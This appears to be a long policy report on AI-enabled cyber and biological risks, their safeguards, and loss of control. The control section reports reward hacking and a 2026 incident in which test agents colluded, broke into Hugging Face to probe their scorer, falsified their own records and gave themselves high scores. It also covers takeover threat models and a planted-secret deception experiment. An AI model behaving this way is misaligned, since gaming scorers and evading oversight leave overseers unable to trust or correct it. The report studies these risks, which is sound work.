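Early access lets defenders use a powerful model before the public can. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. Early access is most useful to the makers of widely used programs, because one repair can protect millions of users. It is less useful to a small hospital that lacks the staff to use the model. A competitor can also end the head start by releasing an equally capable model. GPT-5.5 came out the same month as the Mythos Preview announcement and had similar scores on a range of cyber tests.

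Early access to a frontier model also helps only with flaws that nobody has found yet. Some firms need maintenance staff more. The Korean regulator inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies in 130, often because they had failed to install patches that already existed.

Refusals and monitoring make a closed model harder to misuse. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign through monitoring, then banned the accounts. The security company Straiker claims that criminals used Claude, Grok and Kimi agents to target more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. According to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*, the models refused some requests, so the attackers used code they already had, and Anthropic later revoked their access. Nobody has independently verified the whole account, but it is plausible that refusals slow attackers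 down and make them switch tools.

Attackers can easily switch models. ARTEX works with models from many providers, including open ones, and the safeguards on the open models that AISI tested posed little obstacle. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because people misused it, but copies still circulate. Developers can't make closed models refuse every hacking request without also blocking security staff, who make many of the same requests to find flaws in their own systems. Giving defenders wider access than everyone else is a sensible way around this, provided that someone carefully checks who qualifies.

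Faster patching has the strongest case of the five because it works whichever model the attacker uses. But it is often risky, since a hurried update can break a payment system. In July 2026, South Korea's financial regulator approved immunity for firms whose systems went down during AI security tests or patching, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on responding to AI-related financial cyber threats* (2026). This gives firms one less reason to delay. The regulator had also held an emergency review in April, about six months before the attacks (The Korea Times, 2026). Nearly a quarter of the firms still had deficiencies in October, so warnings and legal protection were not enough. Deadlines with penalties might work better, and the regulator now plans to hold chief executives and boards more accountable.

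Patching also has to get much faster. In 2025, attackers claimed to have used another AI tool, HexStrike, against flaws within hours of their announcement. These claims may be boasts, but they are a good reason to install updates automatically, at least on systems where a brief failure would do little harm.

Network separation limits how far an intruder can get. Korean banks have long had to keep internal systems with customer and transaction data physically apart from networks connected to the internet. The 2026 attacker targeted less protected systems outside the core, such as sales support platforms, which probably helps explain why the leaks included no account numbers. In India, by contrast, some attackers moved from test systems into live systems.

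Separating internal networks from the internet also blocks AI defence tools that run online. The regulator wants to lift the separation requirement fully for firms with sufficient AI and security skills, according to The Investor. It would be safer to keep the separation and allow only particular tools through a monitored connection, because a bank that is skilled at using AI may still not have patched its sales platform.

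Recovery plans cover attacks that succeed. American banks are preparing for failures of online banking, transfers, cash machines and cards, and the European Central Bank told the largest banks to produce concrete protection plans by 31 October (Zerkalo.az's *Крупнейшие банки США готовятся к масштабным кибератакам с использованием ИИ*). India's advisories recommend payment limits, which cost little and are easy to understand. A limit of $1 million a day would keep losses to $3 million over an unwatched three-day weekend, as long as the attacker can't change it.

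The attack on ConnectWise's backup service suggests that when one supplier holds everyone's backups online, a single attack could destroy both the systems and the means of restoring them. Organisations need to keep at least one backup offline and practise restoring from it. Without practice, a hospital may discover during an attack that a restoration it expected to take a day takes three weeks.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

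Willison (2026) relays an argument for defence from Drew Breunig, who noticed in AISI's results that models got further when they could use more tokens. If that continues, an owner can make a system secure by spending more on finding its flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Defenders have some advantages in doing this, because they have the source code, can search openly for as long as they like, and can share the cost with everyone who uses the program. They can also use the best closed models, while many attackers have only older open ones.

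However, after finding a flaw, a defender still has to install the repair on every machine, whereas an attacker needs only one working route. The spending argument also holds only if each system has an owner who can pay. Many hospitals and public bodies run outdated software on small budgets, which is why dozens of organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that there might be only months left to strengthen defences.

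Mythos Preview reportedly found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system built for security. A pessimist can argue that because decades of expert review missed it, many other trusted programs must contain similar flaws. An optimist can reply that OpenBSD's developers can now remove it permanently, and that each old flaw they remove leaves fewer for attackers to find.

AI currently seems to favour attackers against badly maintained systems, but the contest is much closer for well-maintained ones. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank detected the Korean attacker and kept him out. Sceptics note that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence about what will happen when equally capable models have no safeguards.

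Casper expects a temporary shock to computer security, which seems the best guess. New programs should become safer once developers routinely let AI search them for flaws before release. Older systems will improve only if someone repairs or replaces them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks major incidents could come as early as 2027, so a hospital that takes five years to replace its equipment can't rely on defenders eventually gaining the advantage. It needs its suppliers to install security fixes automatically, and it needs a way to treat patients when its computers are down.

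## Biological misuse and how to prevent it

An epidemic can't be undone the way a hospital can restore its computers from a backup after a cyberattack. It can also spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to harm. This helps explain why Amodei gave biology so much space in his 2023 warning. Yet the evidence that AI has raised this danger is more mixed than the evidence on cyberattacks. Models outscore specialist virologists on written tests, but beginners who used models in a real laboratory did not clearly outperform beginners who had only the internet.

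### Knowledge is one barrier of four

To start an epidemic, a person needs knowledge, practical skill, materials and the will to do it. Much of the knowledge is in textbooks and papers. Skill is harder to get because much of it is what researchers call tacit knowledge. Experienced laboratory workers notice when something looks wrong and know what to change, but often can't explain how. Materials have to come from suppliers, who may ask questions. Help with one of these four makes an attack possible only if the attacker has or can get the other three.

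Lack of intent has probably protected people from biological attacks more than anything else. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet such attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

That record is a weaker guide to what would happen if the ability spread. Suppose one person in ten million would seriously attempt an attack. Among 200,000 people with the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.02; among 20 million, it is two. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how AI could make attacks much more likely without changing anyone's intentions. The real increase might be even larger, since years of scientific training tend to filter out unstable people and surround the rest with colleagues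 who would notice odd behavior.

AI can lower the knowledge barrier most easily. It might also lower the skill barrier by helping people work out why an experiment failed. It can do less about materials, because a model can only advise on them. Some people with violent intentions ask models for help. In the Harvard Gazette, Casper mentions an attack in India where models were one source of advice on poisons. But poisons don't spread from person to person, so the case is weak evidence about epidemics.

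### High scores on written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about how to solve problems that come up in virology laboratories. Some questions include images, and the test leaves out openly hazardous material. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) on eight biology tests, ten times each. Between November 2022 and April 2025, the best score on the virology test's text-only questions more than quadrupled. OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

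In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent on the full test, according to SecureBio, which was higher than the score of any expert who had taken it. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had outscored all the experts. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) placed a model called Beam among the best on the text-only questions. The report counts 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which need images, whereas SecureBio counts 322, so scores from different reports may not be directly comparable. Across biology more broadly, SecureBio finds that frontier models have passed its expert baselines and are still improving.

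In a written test, an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to do both and then judge whether the model's answer is good. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can help a trained person than that it can help a beginner. After about 22 hours of conversation with GPT-5.5, SecureBio's specialists similarly thought that its refusals probably limited the help a novice could get, but that it might still help experienced people to plan.

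Reviewers disagree about how much risk this evidence shows. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found much of the research speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* concluded that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. It cites examples of guidance that models gave, but these don't show whether a user could have carried it out.

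### The trial with 153 beginners

Researchers have to test beginners in a laboratory to find out what they can do with a model's advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for parts of the work of making a virus. The staff who assessed their results did not know who had used AI.

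The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

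Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On one basic task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it (P = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off). In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

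The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. If mid-2025 models could turn a typical beginner into a competent laboratory worker within eight weeks, far more than four people would have finished. Even at the top of the confidence interval, only about 17 per cent would have finished.

The trial can't rule out much else. Participants got a stocked laboratory and separate tasks, so it didn't test whether someone could find the materials or put the whole process together. In other ways, their work was harder than a real attacker's, because they could not study at home, work with others or continue after eight weeks. The trial also measured an average, while a catastrophe might need only one exceptionally able user. A group of 77 people is too small to show what the most able person in 10,000 could do.

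The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may help beginners more. How much more depends on why the old ones helped so little. On the task that required the most design work, models often recommended the wrong materials, which better models could fix. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. And 40 per cent of participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, while heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check.

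### Ratings by Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would suggest. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. It called this a precaution. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent, released that July, was the first OpenAI product rated High for biology, a rating for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats.

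Anthropic now separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). In June 2026, it placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. It found that judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave that model the same classification. The Critical rating in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) is for cybersecurity.

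These ratings don't contradict the trial. Developers ask whether they can rule out a dangerous amount of help, while Hong and colleagues asked whether they could detect any help. With little data, the answer to both questions can be no. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 also concerns capable, well-funded groups, which the trial did not study. The stronger evidence from 2026 is about people who already have some of the skill.

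### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters in 2025 about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kill more than 100,000 people. The experts estimated the risk for 2028 under several assumptions. The last column below shows what each estimate would mean over ten years if the annual risk stayed the same, which the experts did not claim.

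| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Risk over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and on gene synthesis | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards lower the risk to 0.4 per cent from 1.25 per cent, not from 1.5 per cent. In that scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, about nine-tenths of the increase.

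The second and third rows seem inconsistent. The world would be far more dangerous if half of all non-experts could make a virus than if a model did well on a test, yet the median risk is slightly lower in the first case (1.25 per cent) than in the second (1.5 per cent). The experts may have taken the test result as a sign of much broader abilities, or people may be unable to distinguish reliably between such small probabilities, in which case the difference means nothing.

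Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the best team before 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast then implies a risk of 1.5 per cent a year. But they answered before Hong and colleagues showed how little a model with high test scores had helped beginners, and some would probably now give the test less weight. A figure between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent seems more reasonable than either end.

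The 0.4 per cent figure is also hypothetical. It applies to a scenario in which developers must keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. In this scenario, major economies also require gene synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives similar figures from a separate model. It considers AI that lets an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which GovAI equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added risk gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. This model also relies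 partly on expert opinion, so its agreement with the first is weaker support than it looks.

### Safeguards inside the model

Protections against biological misuse range from developers' choice of training data to governments' purchases of vaccines. Lead times vary between countries, and those given here are rough judgements.

| Protection | What it can stop | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | A model learning hazardous biology | Months, and it has to happen before training |
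| Classifiers | Harmful requests and answers on a closed model | Weeks to months |
| User checks | Strangers getting specialist help, and repeated attempts | Months |
| Gene synthesis screening | Purchases of dangerous genetic material | One to three years in one country, longer worldwide |
| Disease surveillance | Early spread that nobody notices | Two to five years |
| Protective equipment | Infection of essential workers and the public | One to three years |
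| Vaccines | Severe illness and later waves | Years for research and factories, then months for each new disease |

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data leaves less for an attacker to unlock, because the model never learns it. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says that careful selection of training data makes a model roughly ten times as resistant to tampering, although a modest amount of retraining still overcomes it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant document. Such a model may, like a layperson, be worse at finding the right document or judging it, but nobody seems to have tested this in large models. Casper also points out that a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably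 help with harmful virology, so a developer who filters out the harmful knowledge loses some of the legitimate knowledge too.

A classifier is a separate program that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It is useful even when the model is good at refusing. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it would not help and then gave part of the answer anyway, which a classifier on its output could catch. A classifier only works when it is switched on, and Anthropic's was off for its contractors' chats.

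Casper expects strong protection from a full set of safeguards, but it is expensive. He says the best refusal training usually takes more than a million hours of computing to find weaknesses and train them away. Products from the largest developers still have gaps. On 18 November, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for bombings and other attacks, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. The finding suggests that safeguards built for one danger give little protection against others. It doesn't show that biological safeguards fail, because the attacks were conventional and developers guard biology more closely.

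User checks help with false alarms, a problem that classifiers can't solve alone. Suppose users have ten million conversations about biology in a month, ten of them with a malicious user, and a classifier wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 200. It will flag about 50,000 innocent conversations and at most ten malicious ones. Staff can't investigate them all, and blocking them all would obstruct a lot of ordinary research. If the developer knows that an account belongs to a vaccine laboratory, it can let that account through and examine the rest more closely. It can also notice when one account keeps making suspicious requests.

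Anthropic already offers the same model with different levels of safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with additional limits on high-risk biology. Checks on who can use a less restricted version fail if someone steals an account or if a genuine laboratory worker means harm. The second possibility deserves more attention because trained people may gain the most from current models.

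### Protection outside the model

Gene synthesis companies make genetic material to order for laboratories. If they check what a customer orders and who the customer is, they can stop an attacker who has all the necessary knowledge and skill, whichever AI model gave the advice. But if even one company doesn't check, an attacker can order from it instead.

In a report on regulating the biotechnology industry, the Belfer Center at Harvard recommends that the United States screen all orders above a short minimum length, including private ones, and require companies to report customers who fail the checks. It also recommends a central system that can look at orders across suppliers, licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, and eventually treaties to extend the rules abroad. Extending them will be slow. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological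 and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, more than 100 experts began work on shared safeguards against biological and nuclear risks at a meeting in California in April 2026. The meeting set up a process but did not produce any rules.

Screening software will need regular updates too. GPT-5.5 did well on a SecureBio test of whether models can help someone get past one type of screening, although it fully or partly refused in 23 per cent of attempts. Checking the customer is therefore probably as important as checking the order.

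If these measures fail, surveillance limits the damage by giving people more time to respond. Suppose an outbreak begins with ten cases and doubles every four days. It will reach 320 cases by day 20 and 10,240 by day 40, so finding it on day 20 instead of day 40 means the response begins when the outbreak is 32 times smaller. Surveillance fails when clinics don't test patients, when local officials hide bad news, or when nobody has the authority to act on a warning.

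Protective equipment can work before scientists have identified the pathogen. If each infected person infects three others, and masks and cleaner air prevent 70 per cent of infections, each will infect only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak will shrink. In practice, people wear masks badly or not at all, and stockpiles expire. Protecting only the people who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies is more realistic, and a country can do it by stockpiling equipment.

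Vaccines give more lasting protection but arrive late. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast but far too slow for a wave like omicron's. Governments can shorten the delay by paying for research on whole families of viruses and by keeping factories ready, but both take years and neither guarantees a vaccine against a new disease. Until a vaccine arrives, governments have to rely on equipment and surveillance.

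### Closed and open-weight models

The October 2026 Belfer Center study that Casper co-wrote is a "pre-mortem", an exercise in imagining that a disaster has happened and working out what led to it. According to the study, a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either a poorly protected closed model or an open-weight one. Casper sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. He is less certain about biology than about cyberattacks, because there has been less open research on biology and no major biological incident.

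An attacker using a closed model has to get past the developer's safeguards unnoticed, and the developer can fix a weakness after the first failure. With an open-weight model, the attacker can practise in private for as long as necessary or download a copy whose refusals someone else has already removed. Casper put the number of such copies on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, at about 7,000 in November 2025 and 15,000 in October 2026. Most are probably too weak to help with serious biology, but people routinely strip out refusals and will do the same to stronger models.

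Filtering the training data is the only one of the three safeguards inside a model that survives release, and it weakens when someone retrains the model or gives it documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for developers to test a model's worst case before release, including by deliberately retraining it for harm. This is the right test because a refusal from the original model is almost no evidence of what a modified copy would do. A developer whose retrained model gives meaningful help with biological weapons should keep the weights private, and can still release them later.

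Governments can't rely on this, because not every developer will hold back. If open models trail closed ones by about six months in biology, as Casper estimates for AI in general, an open model as good at virology as the GPT-5.5 of April 2026 would have been due around October. A national screening law takes one to three years. If a government waits for proof that an open model is dangerous before it starts drafting, anyone could download that model for at least a year before the country's gene synthesis companies have binding rules.

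## Loss of control over AI systems and how to reduce the risk

A biological attack needs someone who wants to cause one, but people could lose control of an AI system without anyone meaning harm. The worry is about agents that companies train for ordinary work, such as writing software or running experiments. The argument that such agents could cause a catastrophe has four steps:

1. Training rewards success, which developers measure with a score.
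2. Models learn to get high scores in ways their developers did not intend.
3. More capable agents hide this, or resist when people try to correct them.
4. AI systems take over AI research, and their abilities grow faster than people can check them.

Christiano made this case in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. Pachocki (2026) accepts much of it in *An Alien Mind*, although he is chief scientist of a company that builds these systems. The boldest version is *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. There is now good evidence that training can teach models to cheat, but the evidence that they would resist correction is much weaker.

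### How training can teach a model to cheat

Developers train AI agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. If a developer asks for a working program and scores it by the number of tests it passes, an agent can get the highest score by writing a working program or by tampering with the tests. Researchers call this tampering "reward hacking".

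Christiano warns that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. To see how, suppose a success earns one point, a failure earns nothing, and the developer deducts one point for each cheat it detects. Suppose also that the task is so hard that honest work succeeds only 5 per cent of the time.

| Behaviour | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
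| Honest work | None | 0.05 |
| Clumsy cheat | 95% | 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 |
| Subtle cheat | 10% | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |

Training would eliminate the clumsy cheat and strengthen the subtle one. The developer would see fewer cheats and might think the problem was solved. The deduction would have to exceed 8.5 points before honest work scored higher than cheating, and a deduction that large would do a lot of damage whenever the scorer mistook honest work for cheating. Detecting more of the subtle cheats would be better, as would removing tasks that honest work can hardly ever solve.

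MIRI thinks bad scoring is only part of the problem. Evolution selected people for having surviving descendants, but people acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until junk food was invented. MIRI expects training to give AI systems similar substitutes for the intended goal, which would fail once the systems were capable enough to find new options. The analogy is imperfect, because developers can examine and retrain a model, and MIRI says training is much less random than natural selection. Still, it explains why good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, a gap Pachocki calls the fundamental challenge.

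### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. On 8 July, OpenAI started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack, which began on 11 July. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day.

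The first agents to look for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had included by mistake. Within four hours, agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

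El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports Christiano's account that the agents also took over parts of OpenAI's internal systems in less than a week and began to give themselves high scores. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he describes the harm from this and similar incidents as "very small-scale".

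This is strong evidence for reward hacking, because agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI had told these agents to hack something, some of the tasks were impossible, and only a few per cent of the agents took part, which limits what we can infer from the incident about an agent that books flights. But no developer can promise that every future task will be solvable, and a few per cent of tens of thousands of agents was enough for a serious attack.

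The evidence on concealment is mixed. Agents worked hard to alter their own records, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all of them small trials. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. One of the worst cases was a misleading description of a malicious code change. Pachocki says the agents followed a rule against manipulating humans. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* mentions an agent that refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious.

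Christiano thinks the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Those are big differences, but it might not take much for agents that cheat to start treating people as obstacles, since people are the ones who stop them.

Cooperation between agents is a separate worry. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments that agents gave each other while it was active. A safeguard that checks each agent separately could easily miss a plan divided among hundreds. Greenblatt adds that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, and that most came from a model that OpenAI used internally. Outsiders who tested only OpenAI's public products would have had little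 chance of predicting the attack.

The investigation's three authors spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact what they wrote. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or the later break-in to the company's own systems. One reader on LessWrong wanted such investigators to have the access that American transport accident investigators get, which seems a reasonable standard for an incident of this size.

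The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped isolated test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents like these across all the major AI companies. One badly designed test therefore can't explain them all. But nobody has published the number of runs in which such incidents could have happened, so these reports don't show how often they happen.

### Would a more capable agent resist correction?

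MIRI argues that a useful agent has to be persistent, because finishing a long task means finding ways around obstacles. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that searches for winning moves whatever its opponent does. It doesn't need to want to win in the human sense to do this. If a system were that persistent in the real world, a person trying to switch it off would be another obstacle, even if the system had no survival instinct, because almost any goal is easier to reach while the system is running. Someone trying to change its goal would be an obstacle too.

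However, Stockfish has never tried to stop anyone from closing the program, because it considers only chess moves. It is unclear whether agents with internet access are limited in a similar way. The July agents clearly went beyond their assigned task, which supports MIRI's argument, but they did so to pass a test. That is very different from having a lasting goal that would set them against everyone who might interfere.

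Christiano's version of the argument assumes less than MIRI's. According to El Diario de Sonora, he asks what would happen if the same failure occurred in the AI systems of 2028. Agents that pursue high scores would do better if the people who might correct them were distracted or relied on tools the agents had already compromised. The agents could start inside one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies until nobody could reverse the process.

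Many people doubt that a failure inside one company could snowball like this. Zvi thinks it could, but lists several ways in which it might not. The system might secure its reward and pursue nothing further, or avoid a takeover because it is risky, or people might notice in time. Any of these could well happen in a particular case. But people would need a good outcome every time. If 99 per cent of serious incidents ended harmlessly, the chance that 50 in a row did so would be only about 60 per cent:

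0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

MIRI also warns that people will dismiss the first attempts at deception because they will be clumsy. It cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept the secret during tests and reasoned, though badly, about when to lie to its testers. Because the researchers had planted the secret, the experiment shows that a model can conceal a plan, but not that it would develop one. The July incident is better evidence on that point, since there are no reports that anyone instructed those agents to tamper with their records.

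However, if clumsy deception is a sign of danger and an absence of deception is a sign of skilled deception, no result could be reassuring. A fairer test is whether agents behave the same way when they have good reason to think nobody is watching. Pachocki uses a similar standard, saying that future systems must hold human values whether or not they believe they are supervised.

Even if an agent didn't resist, people might be unwilling to switch it off. According to BetaKit, Christiano pointed out in his second lecture that companies and countries face risks of their own if they stop using AI while others continue. A shutdown would badly disrupt a hospital or bank that has handed most of its work to agents, so its managers would have good reason to hope that the problem was minor.

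### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The last step matters because the other three leave developers time to correct mistakes. When models improve slowly, developers can find a new kind of cheating, change the training and try again, but if AI does the research, it could produce several generations of models before people understand the first.

Evidence that AI speeds up individual programmers is weaker than most people would expect. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI. METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers later became faster with AI, but the results were also compatible with no improvement. Some developers and tasks had dropped out of the sample, so the data may exclude the most enthusiastic users, and the benefit could be much higher for the missing developers and tasks.

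Companies' own figures suggest a faster change. Anthropic's index of its AI research, published in September 2026, measures how much of the work Claude leads. Fortune (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents needed help.

| Evidence | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | Much older models |
| METR, some of the same developers later | Tasks took 18% less time | The range runs from 38% less to 9% more |
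| METR, new developers | Tasks took 4% less time | The range runs from 15% less to 9% more |
| OpenAI, successful agent tasks of four to eight hours | More than half needed a person to intervene | The company's own measurement |
| Anthropic's index, February to August 2026 | Share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |

The share of research work that AI leads can rise rapidly while research speeds up only modestly. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. Sceptics can point out that the remaining human work, such as deciding which ideas to pursue, may be the hardest to automate. OpenAI says researchers hand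 over very little of their high-level planning. But by the same arithmetic, research could become much faster quite suddenly once AI took over the last parts.

Anthropic's own findings seemed to fit this picture for a while. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, though thezvi notes that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's November study then put the pace at nearly double, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

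METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would then have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI speeds up progress by roughly 60 per cent (1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6).

METR's estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline period, may have been unusually slow. Most of the help still comes from AI assisting people rather than working alone. However, METR found no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

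Whether research keeps accelerating depends on whether each advance makes the next one quicker or the remaining problems get harder faster than AI improves, and one measured speed-up can't show which will happen. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months. Five doublings would take about 23 months if each took half as long as the one before, but about 73 months if each took a tenth longer. Christiano considers the existing evidence very uncertain, but thinks this feedback may be strong enough to overcome both harder problems and limits on computing power. In that case, he says, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade.

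According to BetaKit, he cited mathematics as a warning, arguing that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade, and that AI research resembles mathematics. He conceded that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power. A computer can often check whether a proof is correct, whereas testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment. The comparison therefore probably overstates how quickly AI research could accelerate.

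Automating AI research could also become dangerous before AI systems do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility when it argued that one of its models posed very little risk. If AI makes a company's researchers three times as fast, the company may already produce models faster than its safety staff can examine them, even with people still nominally in charge.

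Safety researchers can use AI too, but they may still fall behind because, as Pachocki writes, current training methods improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. For example, it is much easier to measure whether a model scores higher on a coding test than whether it would stay honest in a situation nobody has thought of.

### Protections and their limits

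**Better training** is the most direct protection. Pachocki describes two approaches to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do the right thing by human standards. One gives the model extra reward for following a written set of principles. It works well on average but can fail in situations that training did not cover, as in the July attack. The other builds on what the model has learned from human writing, for instance by training it further on examples of good conduct. But later training on very hard goals can weaken the effect, and the model may learn to give high-minded reasons for whatever raises its score.

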